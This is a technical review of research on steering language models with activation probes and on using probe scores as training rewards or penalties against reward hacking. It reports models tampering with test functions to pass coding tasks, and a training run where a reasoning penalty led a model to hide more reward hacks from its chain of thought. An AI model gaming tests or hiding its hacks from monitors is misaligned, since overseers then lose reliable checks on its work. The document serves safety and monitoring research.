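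*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) uses a probe to decide when to intervene. The probe reads one layer of a small Gemma 4 model and averages the activations over the last ten tokens of each step. When it detects that an agent is looping, drifting off the task or stuck, the system adds guidance to the agent's context. Khan and Khan measured no extra inference time from the probe. Quality improved on average (an effect size of 0.471), mostly on open-ended tasks and tasks where the agent tended to loop. On structured tasks, such as algorithms and database decisions, the guidance either made no difference to quality or lowered it.

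These results are very preliminary. The probe was trained on 35 examples with approximate labels, and the main test ran six tasks three times per condition. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study, and it does not measure accuracy on a standard benchmark. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent checking a long list of cases may look as if it is looping.

The LessWrong post *steering models by editing their chain of thought* compared several ways of inserting redirecting text into reasoning. Inserting it at random generally worked best across five settings, including reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. A builder should therefore compare a probe-triggered prompt with the same prompt inserted equally often at random points, to check whether the trigger helps.

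### Steering the activations

Steering changes the residual stream itself. With $v$ as the direction for the unwanted property, scaled to length 1, the simplest version subtracts a fixed amount of it from every token's activation:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the same whether or not the property is present. Removing the direction instead subtracts however much of it the activation contains:

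$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

A cap subtracts only the excess over a limit $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\,v$$

A conditional version of the first formula acts only when the probe's score $s$ passes a threshold $c$:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h - \alpha v & \text{if } s > c \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*GAPS* (2026) describes two published variants. CAST turns the steering on when the activation aligns well enough with a separate condition direction. DSAS makes the steering strength depend on a probe's output, so the steering fades in gradually.

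Suppose a suspicious token has a component of 3 along $v$, and an ordinary token has a component of 1. The table shows how much of each component remains with $\alpha$ = 2, $\tau$ = 1.5, and a probe that measures the component and acts when it exceeds 2.

| Method | Suspicious token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 | 1 |
| Subtract a fixed amount | 1 | −1 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
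| Cap | 1.5 | 1 |
| Subtract only above the threshold | 1 | 1 |

The cap and the conditional version don't change the ordinary token's reading. The fixed subtraction lowers it to −1, a value the model may rarely produce without intervention.

### What constant steering costs

In the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) steered models to acknowledge what had influenced their answers. They report recovering up to 46% of monitorability with collateral effects below 5%, but neither figure measures task accuracy. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the 46% covers only traces that were unfaithful before steering, and that the collateral effects are traces that steering made unfaithful.

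Nguyen and colleagues did measure accuracy. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and steered every generated token. Steering reliably increased how often the model acknowledged the hint only in the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The effect was strongest on MMLU, where acknowledgement rose from 62% to 89%. Among answers that matched the hint, the share that did not acknowledge it fell from 31% to 5%.

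The largest drop in accuracy, 7 points, came from the same model on the same benchmark. In other settings, accuracy changed little and sometimes improved, but the steering often had little effect there. The share of looping or incoherent traces rose by 2 to 3 points on average. Since every question included a misleading hint, the study does not show how steering would affect performance on ordinary questions.

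*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, found a much worse trade-off. It extracted a "cheating direction" from a coding model using ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that tempt models to exploit the tests, and subtracted it at several layers. Steering throughout cut the cheating rate on 103 tasks from 7.8% to 1.0%, but the share of tasks solved legitimately also fell, from 23.3% to 13.5%. Steering only while the model read the prompt was worse on both measures, with 3.8% cheating and 12.6% solved legitimately.

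On the tasks where the model cheated most, steering on the prompt alone eliminated cheating, and the model solved 31.3% of the tasks legitimately. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and legitimately solved 50%. These percentages would fit a subset of as few as 16 tasks, so the difference between the two methods may be due to chance.

The most careful accuracy measurements come from VERS, although its purpose is to shorten reasoning and not to make it safer. Vitenko built a direction $N$ that makes the model continue its solution instead of doubting it, and added it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

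$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

Here $\alpha$ = 1 adds a vector of the same length as the activation. Nguyen and colleagues' $\alpha$ is an absolute length, so the strengths in the next table are not comparable across studies.

| Steering | Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge hints, $\alpha$ = 5 | Gemma 3, 12B | MMLU with misleading hints | about 65% | about 58% |
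| Continue without doubting, $\alpha$ = 1 | Qwen3, 1.7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Same | Same | MATH-500 | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Same | Same | 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| Same, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Same | Same | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Same, $\alpha$ = 1.5 | Qwen3, 235B | Same | 83.4% | 77.8% |

The loss grew with difficulty. Within MATH-500, it was zero on the easiest of five levels and 8.2 points on the hardest, so an average over mostly easy questions would have hidden it. The much larger model still lost 5.6 points on the competition problems.

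Random directions of the same strength lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 0.2 points. The damage therefore seems to come from this direction's specific effect, perhaps suppressing checks that the model needed, rather than from disturbing the activations in general. A direction against harmful behaviour might reduce accuracy on mathematics less, or it might suppress something else that ordinary tasks need.

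### Whether a condition reduces the cost

The argument for conditional steering is simple. If constant steering costs $L$ points of accuracy on harmless tasks, and a gate switches it on for a share $f$ of those tasks, the expected cost is roughly

$$f \times L$$

If the gate triggered steering on 5% of tasks, an 8-point loss would shrink to 0.4 points. This assumes steering hurts those tasks about as much as the average task. As with false alarms, the 5% has to be a share of tasks, not tokens.

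*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested the argument on 300 medical questions. Constant steering, meant to correct errors, corrected 39 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 8.0 points. Steering only when a probe predicted a wrong answer reduced the loss to about zero in the best variants, but no variant reliably improved accuracy.

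The gate was far from selective. It was trained on the last token of each text, and during generation it estimated a below-50% probability of being correct at 93% of tokens. Even with a threshold of 30%, the system steered 61% of tokens. A gate needs training examples from the middle of a trace, and its builder should check how often it triggers steering there.

Vitenko's test was less encouraging. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 84% whether the next paragraph would start a useful check, meaning one that turned a wrong answer into a right one. When the probe predicted a useful check, the system skipped steering at that paragraph break and the next three. On 400 hard mathematics questions, this did not preserve more accuracy than skipping the same share of breaks at random. Accuracy was an estimated 1.0 point lower than with random skipping (95% interval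 for the difference, −2.7 to +0.6), and using the probe also saved fewer tokens.

Useful checks are rare, which may explain part of the failure. In the base model's traces, only 1.8% of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, so most of the gate's positive predictions were probably false alarms. Steering also changes the activations that the gate reads later, and a test on saved traces would not capture this change.

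Two studies report accuracy on ordinary benchmarks as well as safety results. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) identifies one activation direction for each of 20 kinds of harm. Its system applies a direction only when the current activation is closer to the average unsafe example than to the average safe one. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this cut the number of unsafe outputs by 40.8% and kept 97.7% of the average accuracy on BBH, GSM8K and MMLU. The accuracy figure is more credible because the researchers did not use those benchmarks to choose the directions or thresholds. Of the three models they steered, this one had the best trade-off between safety and accuracy.

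*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a cap. Its direction runs from other personas towards the model's usual assistant persona, so the cap is a minimum:

$$h' = h - \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\,v$$

The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile across 912,000 sample responses, some from the default assistant and some from role-play. They applied the cap at every token in 8 of 64 layers of Qwen3 32B and 16 of 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

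The cap cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time without the cap, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still succeed. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same benchmarks, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

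This cap probably acts on ordinary text often, because the 25th percentile is close to the average for normal assistant responses. It may reduce accuracy so little because it raises a reading only as far as the threshold, and the shortfall is small for most of those responses. Such a limit needs recalibrating for new conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English do not transfer to other languages.

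Applying a harmful intervention only when a condition is met can reduce the damage it does, and caps and selective directions can lower scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. It is still unclear whether a probe-based gate works better than simply steering less often, and Vitenko's is the only one of these tests designed to find out.

### How to measure the accuracy loss

A developer can measure the effect of an intervention with the following procedure, much of which comes from VERS:

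1. **Choose the settings first.** Pick the direction, layer, strength and threshold on development questions, then freeze them. Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. Vitenko required the whole 95% interval to stay above −2 points.
2. **Run the model with and without the intervention on the same prompts.** Keep the temperature, token limit and software the same, and use at least four random seeds. Count an answer that never arrives or hits the token limit as wrong.
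3. **Include harmless and risky tasks.** The harmless ones should include hard problems and subjects close to the monitored harm, such as security work for a cyberattack probe. Record how often the intervention fires on each group.
4. **Vary the strength.** Plot accuracy on harmless tasks and the rate of unwanted behaviour against $\alpha$, including zero. Give $\alpha$ as a share of the activation's length so that others can compare it.
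5. **Add controls.** Steer along random directions at the same strength, trigger the intervention equally often at random, and try a plain instruction in the prompt.

As steering gets stronger, its benefit can level off while the accuracy loss keeps growing. In one of Vitenko's comparisons, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the tokens saved from 29.8% to 32.2% and the accuracy loss from 1.6 to 3.1 points. At $\alpha$ = 2, the 235-billion-parameter model hit its token limit in 39% of attempts on the competition problems. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that the benefit of steering a model to follow its task more faithfully peaked, then collapsed at about twice the best strength.

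Steering can offer little advantage over an instruction in the prompt. On the 997 GSM8K questions that the small model almost always solved, asking for a concise solution saved 37.0% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, while steering saved 42.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

The test also needs enough questions. If the intervention changes whether the answer is correct on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, and the net loss is small, the 95% interval for the accuracy change extends about

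$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

to either side. With $d$ = 10%, a single run on 500 questions gives an interval of ±2.8 points, too wide to rule out a 2-point loss even if the measured change is zero. With 2,000 questions it narrows to ±1.4. Several samples per question reduce the noise further, but they can't replace a wider range of questions.

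## Using the readings as a reward or penalty in training

If training on a probe's score makes a model less likely to do what the probe detects, the trained model needs no intervention at run time, so false alarms don't affect its users. But errors in the score during training can lower the model's accuracy on every later task.

### Two ways to use a score in training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The simplest way to use a probe is to subtract its score from the reward:

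$$R'_i = R_i - \lambda s_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $s_i$ is the probe's pooled score for that answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The probe acts as part of the grader, so its score affects training only by changing which sampled answers become more likely.

The coding experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several answers to the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

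$$A_i = \frac{R'_i - \text{mean}(R')}{\text{std}(R')}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers to a coding problem. One is correct, one cheats by tampering with the tests, and two are wrong. The grader gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for proper formatting. The probe flags only the cheating answer, which incurs a 3-point penalty.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
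|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Cheats | 3.5 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

Training without the penalty encourages cheating as much as solving the problem, while adding the penalty makes only the correct answer more likely. But if the probe wrongly flags the correct answer too, all four rewards are 0.5 and the model learns nothing from this problem.

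The second way is to add the score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L' = L + \lambda\, s(h_\theta)$$

The activation $h_\theta$ depends on the model's weights $\theta$, so the training algorithm can work out how each weight affects the score. For a linear probe, this gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta s = s(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta (w \cdot h_\theta)$$

The three-number activation (2, −1, 0.5) from the first worked example scored 0.73. The gradient of that score with respect to the activation is (0.16, −0.08, 0.24), so training to lower the score pushes the first and third numbers down and the second up. It can do this even if the model keeps writing the same text. The main advantage of the loss term is that it provides a signal at every token without sampling and comparing answers. However, it acts directly on the reading and only indirectly on the behaviour. All the experiments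 below changed the reward and did not pass gradients through the probe.

### Why a whole-answer penalty misplaces blame

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a trace has 400 steps and only one contains the decision to cheat, a penalty discourages the other 399 just as strongly. Much of this effect averages out over many samples, because ordinary steps also appear in answers that the probe didn't flag. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, suggest that the averaging works less well when the monitor is inaccurate. They think some of the penalty from a monitor that was right 70% of the time fell on parts of the solutions that had nothing to do with cheating.

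A per-step penalty would count only the scores from a given step onwards, since a step can't affect readings that the probe has already taken:

$$G_k = R - \lambda \sum_{j \ge k} s_j$$

With a reward of 1, $\lambda$ = 1 and three steps that score 0, 0.9 and 0, the values of $G_k$ are 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The third step is no longer penalized for the second step's score, but the first step still is, because it may have led to the second.

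To find out whether it did, the trainer needs to know what usually follows the first step. It could train another network to predict this, but GRPO was designed to avoid needing one. It could instead sample several continuations from each step, but four continuations at each of 400 steps would mean 1,600 extra partial answers per trace. The probe also has to be reliable on single steps. It must distinguish a step where the model plans to cheat from one where the model considers cheating and rejects it, or training will discourage the model from thinking the problem through. Wong, Engels and Nanda propose token-level rewards as future work, but nobody has tested them in this setting.

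### The first reward-hacking benchmark

*Steering RL Training* is useful because the model learned to cheat without anyone prompting it to. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but a deliberate loophole let the model replace this function with its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in 79% of answers on test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

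The researchers then trained the model with a 3-point penalty on every answer that a monitor flagged. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. To see how accurate a monitor has to be, they also flipped a tenth of the true labels at random. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Runs that learned to cheat | Cheating after training |
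|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All | 79% |
| True labels | 100% | None | about 0% |
| True labels, 10% flipped | 90% | 1 of 3 | 15% |
| Linear probe | 80% | None | 0% |

The 15% is an average over several runs. In most runs in the study, the model either hardly cheated or ended with a cheating rate of 40 to 60%. Each monitor had only three runs, so a single run accounts for the difference between 0% and 15%.

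It may still seem odd that a less accurate monitor did better. The researchers suggest that the probe might detect something that precedes the cheating. A simpler possibility is that accuracy combines missed cheating and false alarms, which have different effects. If almost all answers are honest, a monitor that catches all cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest answers has an accuracy of about 80%. The monitor with flipped labels misses 10% of the cheating, and this turns out to be enough to make cheating pay:

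$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so on problems the model can't solve, cheating is the better strategy despite the penalty. For a monitor that catches a share $r$ of the cheating, the average reward for cheating is $3.5 - r\lambda$. This falls below 0.5 only if

$$\lambda > \frac{3}{r}$$

With $r$ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 points, but the researchers set it at 3. A larger penalty also makes each false alarm more damaging, so raising it indefinitely does not solve the problem.

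The penalties affected coding accuracy mainly through these false alarms. Models trained with the true labels solved more problems than the same model trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, coding accuracy generally fell as the monitor got worse. A language-model judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection, because it caught 85 to 95% of the cheating, but it significantly reduced how much the model learned.

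Screening, or dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, preserved coding accuracy slightly better. At equal monitor accuracy, the advantage was 2.3 percentage points (95% interval, 0.3 to 4.3). But screening was worse at preventing cheating, and the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs that used the probe for screening.

Collecting activations increased the compute for a training run by about 46%, from about 12 GPU-hours to 17.5. An ordinary run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. A run with a fifth GPU to collect activations took about three and a half hours and cost around $60. Most of the extra compute could probably be avoided by collecting activations while the model generates its answers, instead of in a separate pass.

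All runs had Qwen's thinking mode switched off to save money. The benchmark therefore tests penalties on finished code, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before writing the code.

### The result did not hold up in a larger test

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. They report that the model still learned to cheat in most runs with a plain probe penalty (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

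| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | Cheating on similar coding problems | Datasets from outside the benchmark |
| Cheating with a plain probe penalty | No runs | Most runs |
| Coding accuracy with a plain probe penalty | Depended on the monitor's accuracy | Slightly below the untrained model |

The last row shows the worst result for using probes this way. The penalty did not reliably stop the cheating, and it left the model no better at coding than before training. A penalty based on a language-model judge left the model slightly better than before training but far behind the clean baseline.

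The new study doesn't entirely contradict the old one, because the probes differed. When the researchers trained a probe on cheating from three runs without a penalty and then repeated those runs with one, the model didn't learn to cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs that presented the training problems in a different order, although it became less reliable during those runs. So a probe trained on examples of the specific cheating can work, but a developer who already has such examples could usually just close the loophole.

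Simulated monitors, whose labels were randomly flipped to give 70% or 90% accuracy, now matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors follow no pattern, so training can't favour the answers that a monitor tends to get wrong. A probe's AUROC on saved data is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty.

Four language models used as judges performed similarly on a test before training, but the more capable ones generally performed better during it. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

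### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward came from the monitor during the first 20 training steps, before cheating had emerged:

$$D = \text{average of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

Runs with a higher $D$ were less likely to learn to cheat (correlation −0.65). Small penalties, and monitors that flagged few answers, did not reduce cheating. But when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs broke down and the models gave only incorrect answers.

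Screening removed the pressure on the probe's readings, which stayed stable throughout training. Some models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had always been poor at detecting. The researchers recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, even though penalties prevented cheating better in their first study. That advice makes sense if the developer also wants to use the probe after training.

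Easier problems helped whether or not there was a monitor. When the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, every unmonitored run learned to cheat. When it could solve 49%, only 60% did, and cheating started about 70 steps later on average. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ earns

$$0.5 + 3p - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3p$$

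The last term is the reward lost to false alarms. Cheating gets a reward of 0.8, so honesty gets a higher reward only if $p$ is above 20%. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so a high average success rate isn't enough if the training set includes many problems that the model almost never solves.

The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the plain probe penalty had no effect. With screening, a lower threshold and easier questions, the probe reduced this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, while performance fell by 1.2 points. In a biography task, where the model could earn reward by inventing facts, the improved probe reduced the behaviour by only 9 points, while an improved judge reduced it by 86.2. The probe caught 68% of the cases in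 its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

The study concludes that no method completely prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. But an earlier version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reported that the best interventions matched the clean baseline without a significant increase in hacking.

### Adjusting the advantage with a general direction

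Developers often won't have examples of the cheating in advance, so Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other described doing the job properly. The difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups gave a "shortcut" direction. During coding tasks, this direction separated cheating from other answers with an AUROC of 97%, while directions for unrelated properties such as formality scored between 51% and 57%.

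Their method, Advantage Modification, compares each answer's reading $s_i$ with the others in its group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the group's average reading and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. Only answers with above-average readings lose reward. In simplified form, with one reward per answer, the two versions of the penalty are

$$\text{additive: } R'_i = R_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0)$$

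$$\text{multiplicative: } R'_i = R_i\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i)\bigr) \quad \text{if } z_i > 0$$

GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards. Applying the penalty first matters because the group's average then reflects it.

The choice of formula greatly affected the results, and the values in the table help explain why. The table uses this study's rewards, as before, and sets $z$ = 1 for answers with high readings.

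| Answer | Original reward | Additive, $\alpha$ = 2 | Multiplicative, $\alpha$ = 1 | Multiplicative, $\alpha$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, high reading | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Wrong, high reading | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, low reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the multiplicative penalty at $\alpha$ = 2 gives cheating a lower reward than an honest wrong answer. This fits the results for the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini model, which cheated in 64.8% of cases with the additive penalty, 84.0% with the multiplicative penalty at $\alpha$ = 1, and 24.9% with the multiplicative penalty at $\alpha$ = 2.

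The next table gives each model's cheating rate and the share of LeetCode problems it solved. Wu and Tang closed the loophole when measuring the share solved, so cheating could not raise it. Phi and Llama also had a clean baseline.

| Model | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, multiplicative penalty | Solved, no penalty | Solved, multiplicative penalty | Solved, clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
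| Phi-4-mini, 4B | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% | – |
| Qwen3, 8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% | – |

The penalty recovered most of the coding ability that the models would otherwise have lost, though Phi and Llama remained 3.2 and 1.7 points below the clean baseline. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they remained 3.0 and 1.1 points below. When Wu and Tang used the penalty in training without a loophole, performance barely changed. Phi scored 15.0% instead of 15.2%, and Llama stayed at 6.8%. This small effect matters to a developer who doesn't know whether a training environment has a loophole.

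It is a little surprising that the penalty did so little harm there. At $\alpha$ = 2, the multiplicative formula removes the whole reward from any answer with an above-average reading, and every group whose readings vary has some such answers, even if all its answers are honest. Perhaps these penalties were unrelated to correctness and mostly averaged out.

The paper is also unclear about where the reading is taken. It describes using the activation at the last token of the prompt, but that activation is the same for every answer to the prompt, so $z$ would always be zero. The reading presumably comes from the answer instead. Anyone reproducing the method should settle this first.

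A penalty that used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge came fairly close, with 31.6% cheating for Phi and 23.6% for Llama. Removing the shortcut direction while the models generated their training answers was much less effective, with 72.3% cheating for Phi and 53.4% for Llama. Wu and Tang did not compare their method with a probe trained on labelled cheating. Their training ran for 200 steps, and later results from Wong and colleagues are a reason to try longer runs before relying on these figures.

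### Reading a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations

A program could check the answers in the coding experiments, but training on a probe's score is more tempting when no easy check exists. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried it on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct its own mistakes in long factual answers.

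The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the claims in an answer that someone could check, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable statement.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The model's reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the statement is readable and on topic.

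All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Each reward is for how the model handles one claim, which removes much of the uncertainty about which part of a long answer was at fault.

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being trained. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones, the reward for a text $y$ depends on $s(h_{\theta_0}(y))$ rather than $s(h_\theta(y))$, so training can change the score only by changing what the model writes. This requires running a second model on all the text. The copy's activations also reflect how the original model processes the text, which may miss something specific to the trained model.

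The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of this did not come from training on the probes' scores:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 13 |

A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for general readers, notes that inserting the untrained model's corrections already gives a 24.9-point reduction through the second effect. The 58% also depends on sampling 32 versions of each correction and using the reward probes to choose among them.

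Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes, compared with about $344,000 for Gemini with web search, or about 90 times as much. Goodfire gives a total of roughly $2,500 for 360 steps and says the same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini. The two sets of figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion that probes are much cheaper.

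Accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed. Of ten benchmarks, the largest drop was on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, and MATH fell from 23.3% to 23.0%. However, Gemma's developers had reported 94.4% on GSM8K and 83.8% on MATH for the same model. The evaluation here captured so little of the model's mathematical ability that it could easily have missed some damage to it.

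After training, the model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors just by saying less. In pairwise comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer as better 50.9% of the time. Gemini supplied the training labels and judged the results, so its mistakes could have affected both, although the researchers checked many of its judgements by hand.

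### When a probe replaces the real reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, shows how badly training on a probe's readings can go. A half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reached a target. A probe at the end of the model's written reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 98%. The experiment therefore tests a reward or penalty based on reasoning, unlike the benchmark with thinking switched off.

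When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe only to choose among 16 answers, it raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. They then ran training twice, for 100 steps each time, with the probe's score as the only reward. One run started from a model they had already trained to solve the task, and the other started from a less trained model.

| Starting model | Probe score, start | Probe score, end | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, end |
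|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the task | 0.45 | 0.99 | 57% | 32% |
| Less trained | 0.47 | 0.99 | 30% | 17% |

The first model's accuracy fell by 25 points. In a separate test that counted only the first answer in each response, its accuracy fell by 31 points, and the second model's fell by 22, from 29.0% to 7.3%. By the end of training, the probe rated almost every answer as correct. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level for the first 30 steps of the first run, so a short trial would have looked safe.

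The project read activations from a separate copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, but regularly replaced the copy with the latest version, which may be one reason the outcomes differed. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by other ratings, used a much larger model and trained it on a different task, so nobody can tell from these two studies which difference mattered most.

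Yeung and Ramaswamy tested two safer designs. One multiplied the probe's score by a program's check of the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{check}} \times s$$

The check gave a wrong answer a reward of at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe score could not give that answer a high reward. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when the check was the only reward. In the other design, the researchers used the probe to select four of every eight sampled answers for training and the check to reward them. Accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was significant when the researchers counted one answer per problem, but there was no collapse.

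They also propose using the probe only to predict the average reward that GRPO-like methods subtract:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j$$

The amount subtracted from answer $i$ depends only on the other $n-1$ answers, so on average it doesn't change what training rewards. Subtracting it could make training less noisy, though Yeung and Ramaswamy did not run this version. All three designs need a reliable check of the answer, which is missing in the cases where a probe would be most valuable as a reward.

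### The dispute over training on internals

The main objection is that training on a monitor's readings can make the monitor less reliable, so developers may lose a safety tool. This would matter more for a deception probe than for a hallucination probe. Someone can find out that a hallucination probe has stopped working by checking facts, but if a deception probe stops working, there may be no other evidence that anything is wrong.

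Goodfire replies that developers can split their tools as they split data, using some for training and keeping others for testing. It also argues that if a probe reads a frozen copy of the model and no gradients pass through the probe, training can change the behaviour more easily than it can teach the model to evade the probe. In its experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. The section "Checking the monitor after the model changes" discusses this kind of check. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious and accept that further training could produce a different result.

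The reply works only if the tools kept out of training fail for different reasons than the tools used in it. Wong and colleagues have the most relevant evidence, although it concerns judges that read text rather than activations. In three runs with a penalty based on Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34%. A second judge of the same kind is therefore a poor held-out test. A probe might be a better check on a text monitor, or a text monitor on a probe, but these experiments did not test that.

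The case for training on a probe seems strongest when an outside check exists but is too expensive to use on every answer, as with web searches for factual claims. The developer can then check a small sample of answers throughout training and stop when the probe's scores diverge from the results of those checks. Without such a check, results so far are not encouraging enough to justify giving up a working deception monitor by training on it. Wong and colleagues' work is still valuable because it shows, in open experiments, which uses of probes in training fail.

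### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google had a similar problem with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

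During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, this share stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably the cause.

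If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned in the reasoning, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number mentioned therefore fell from about 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

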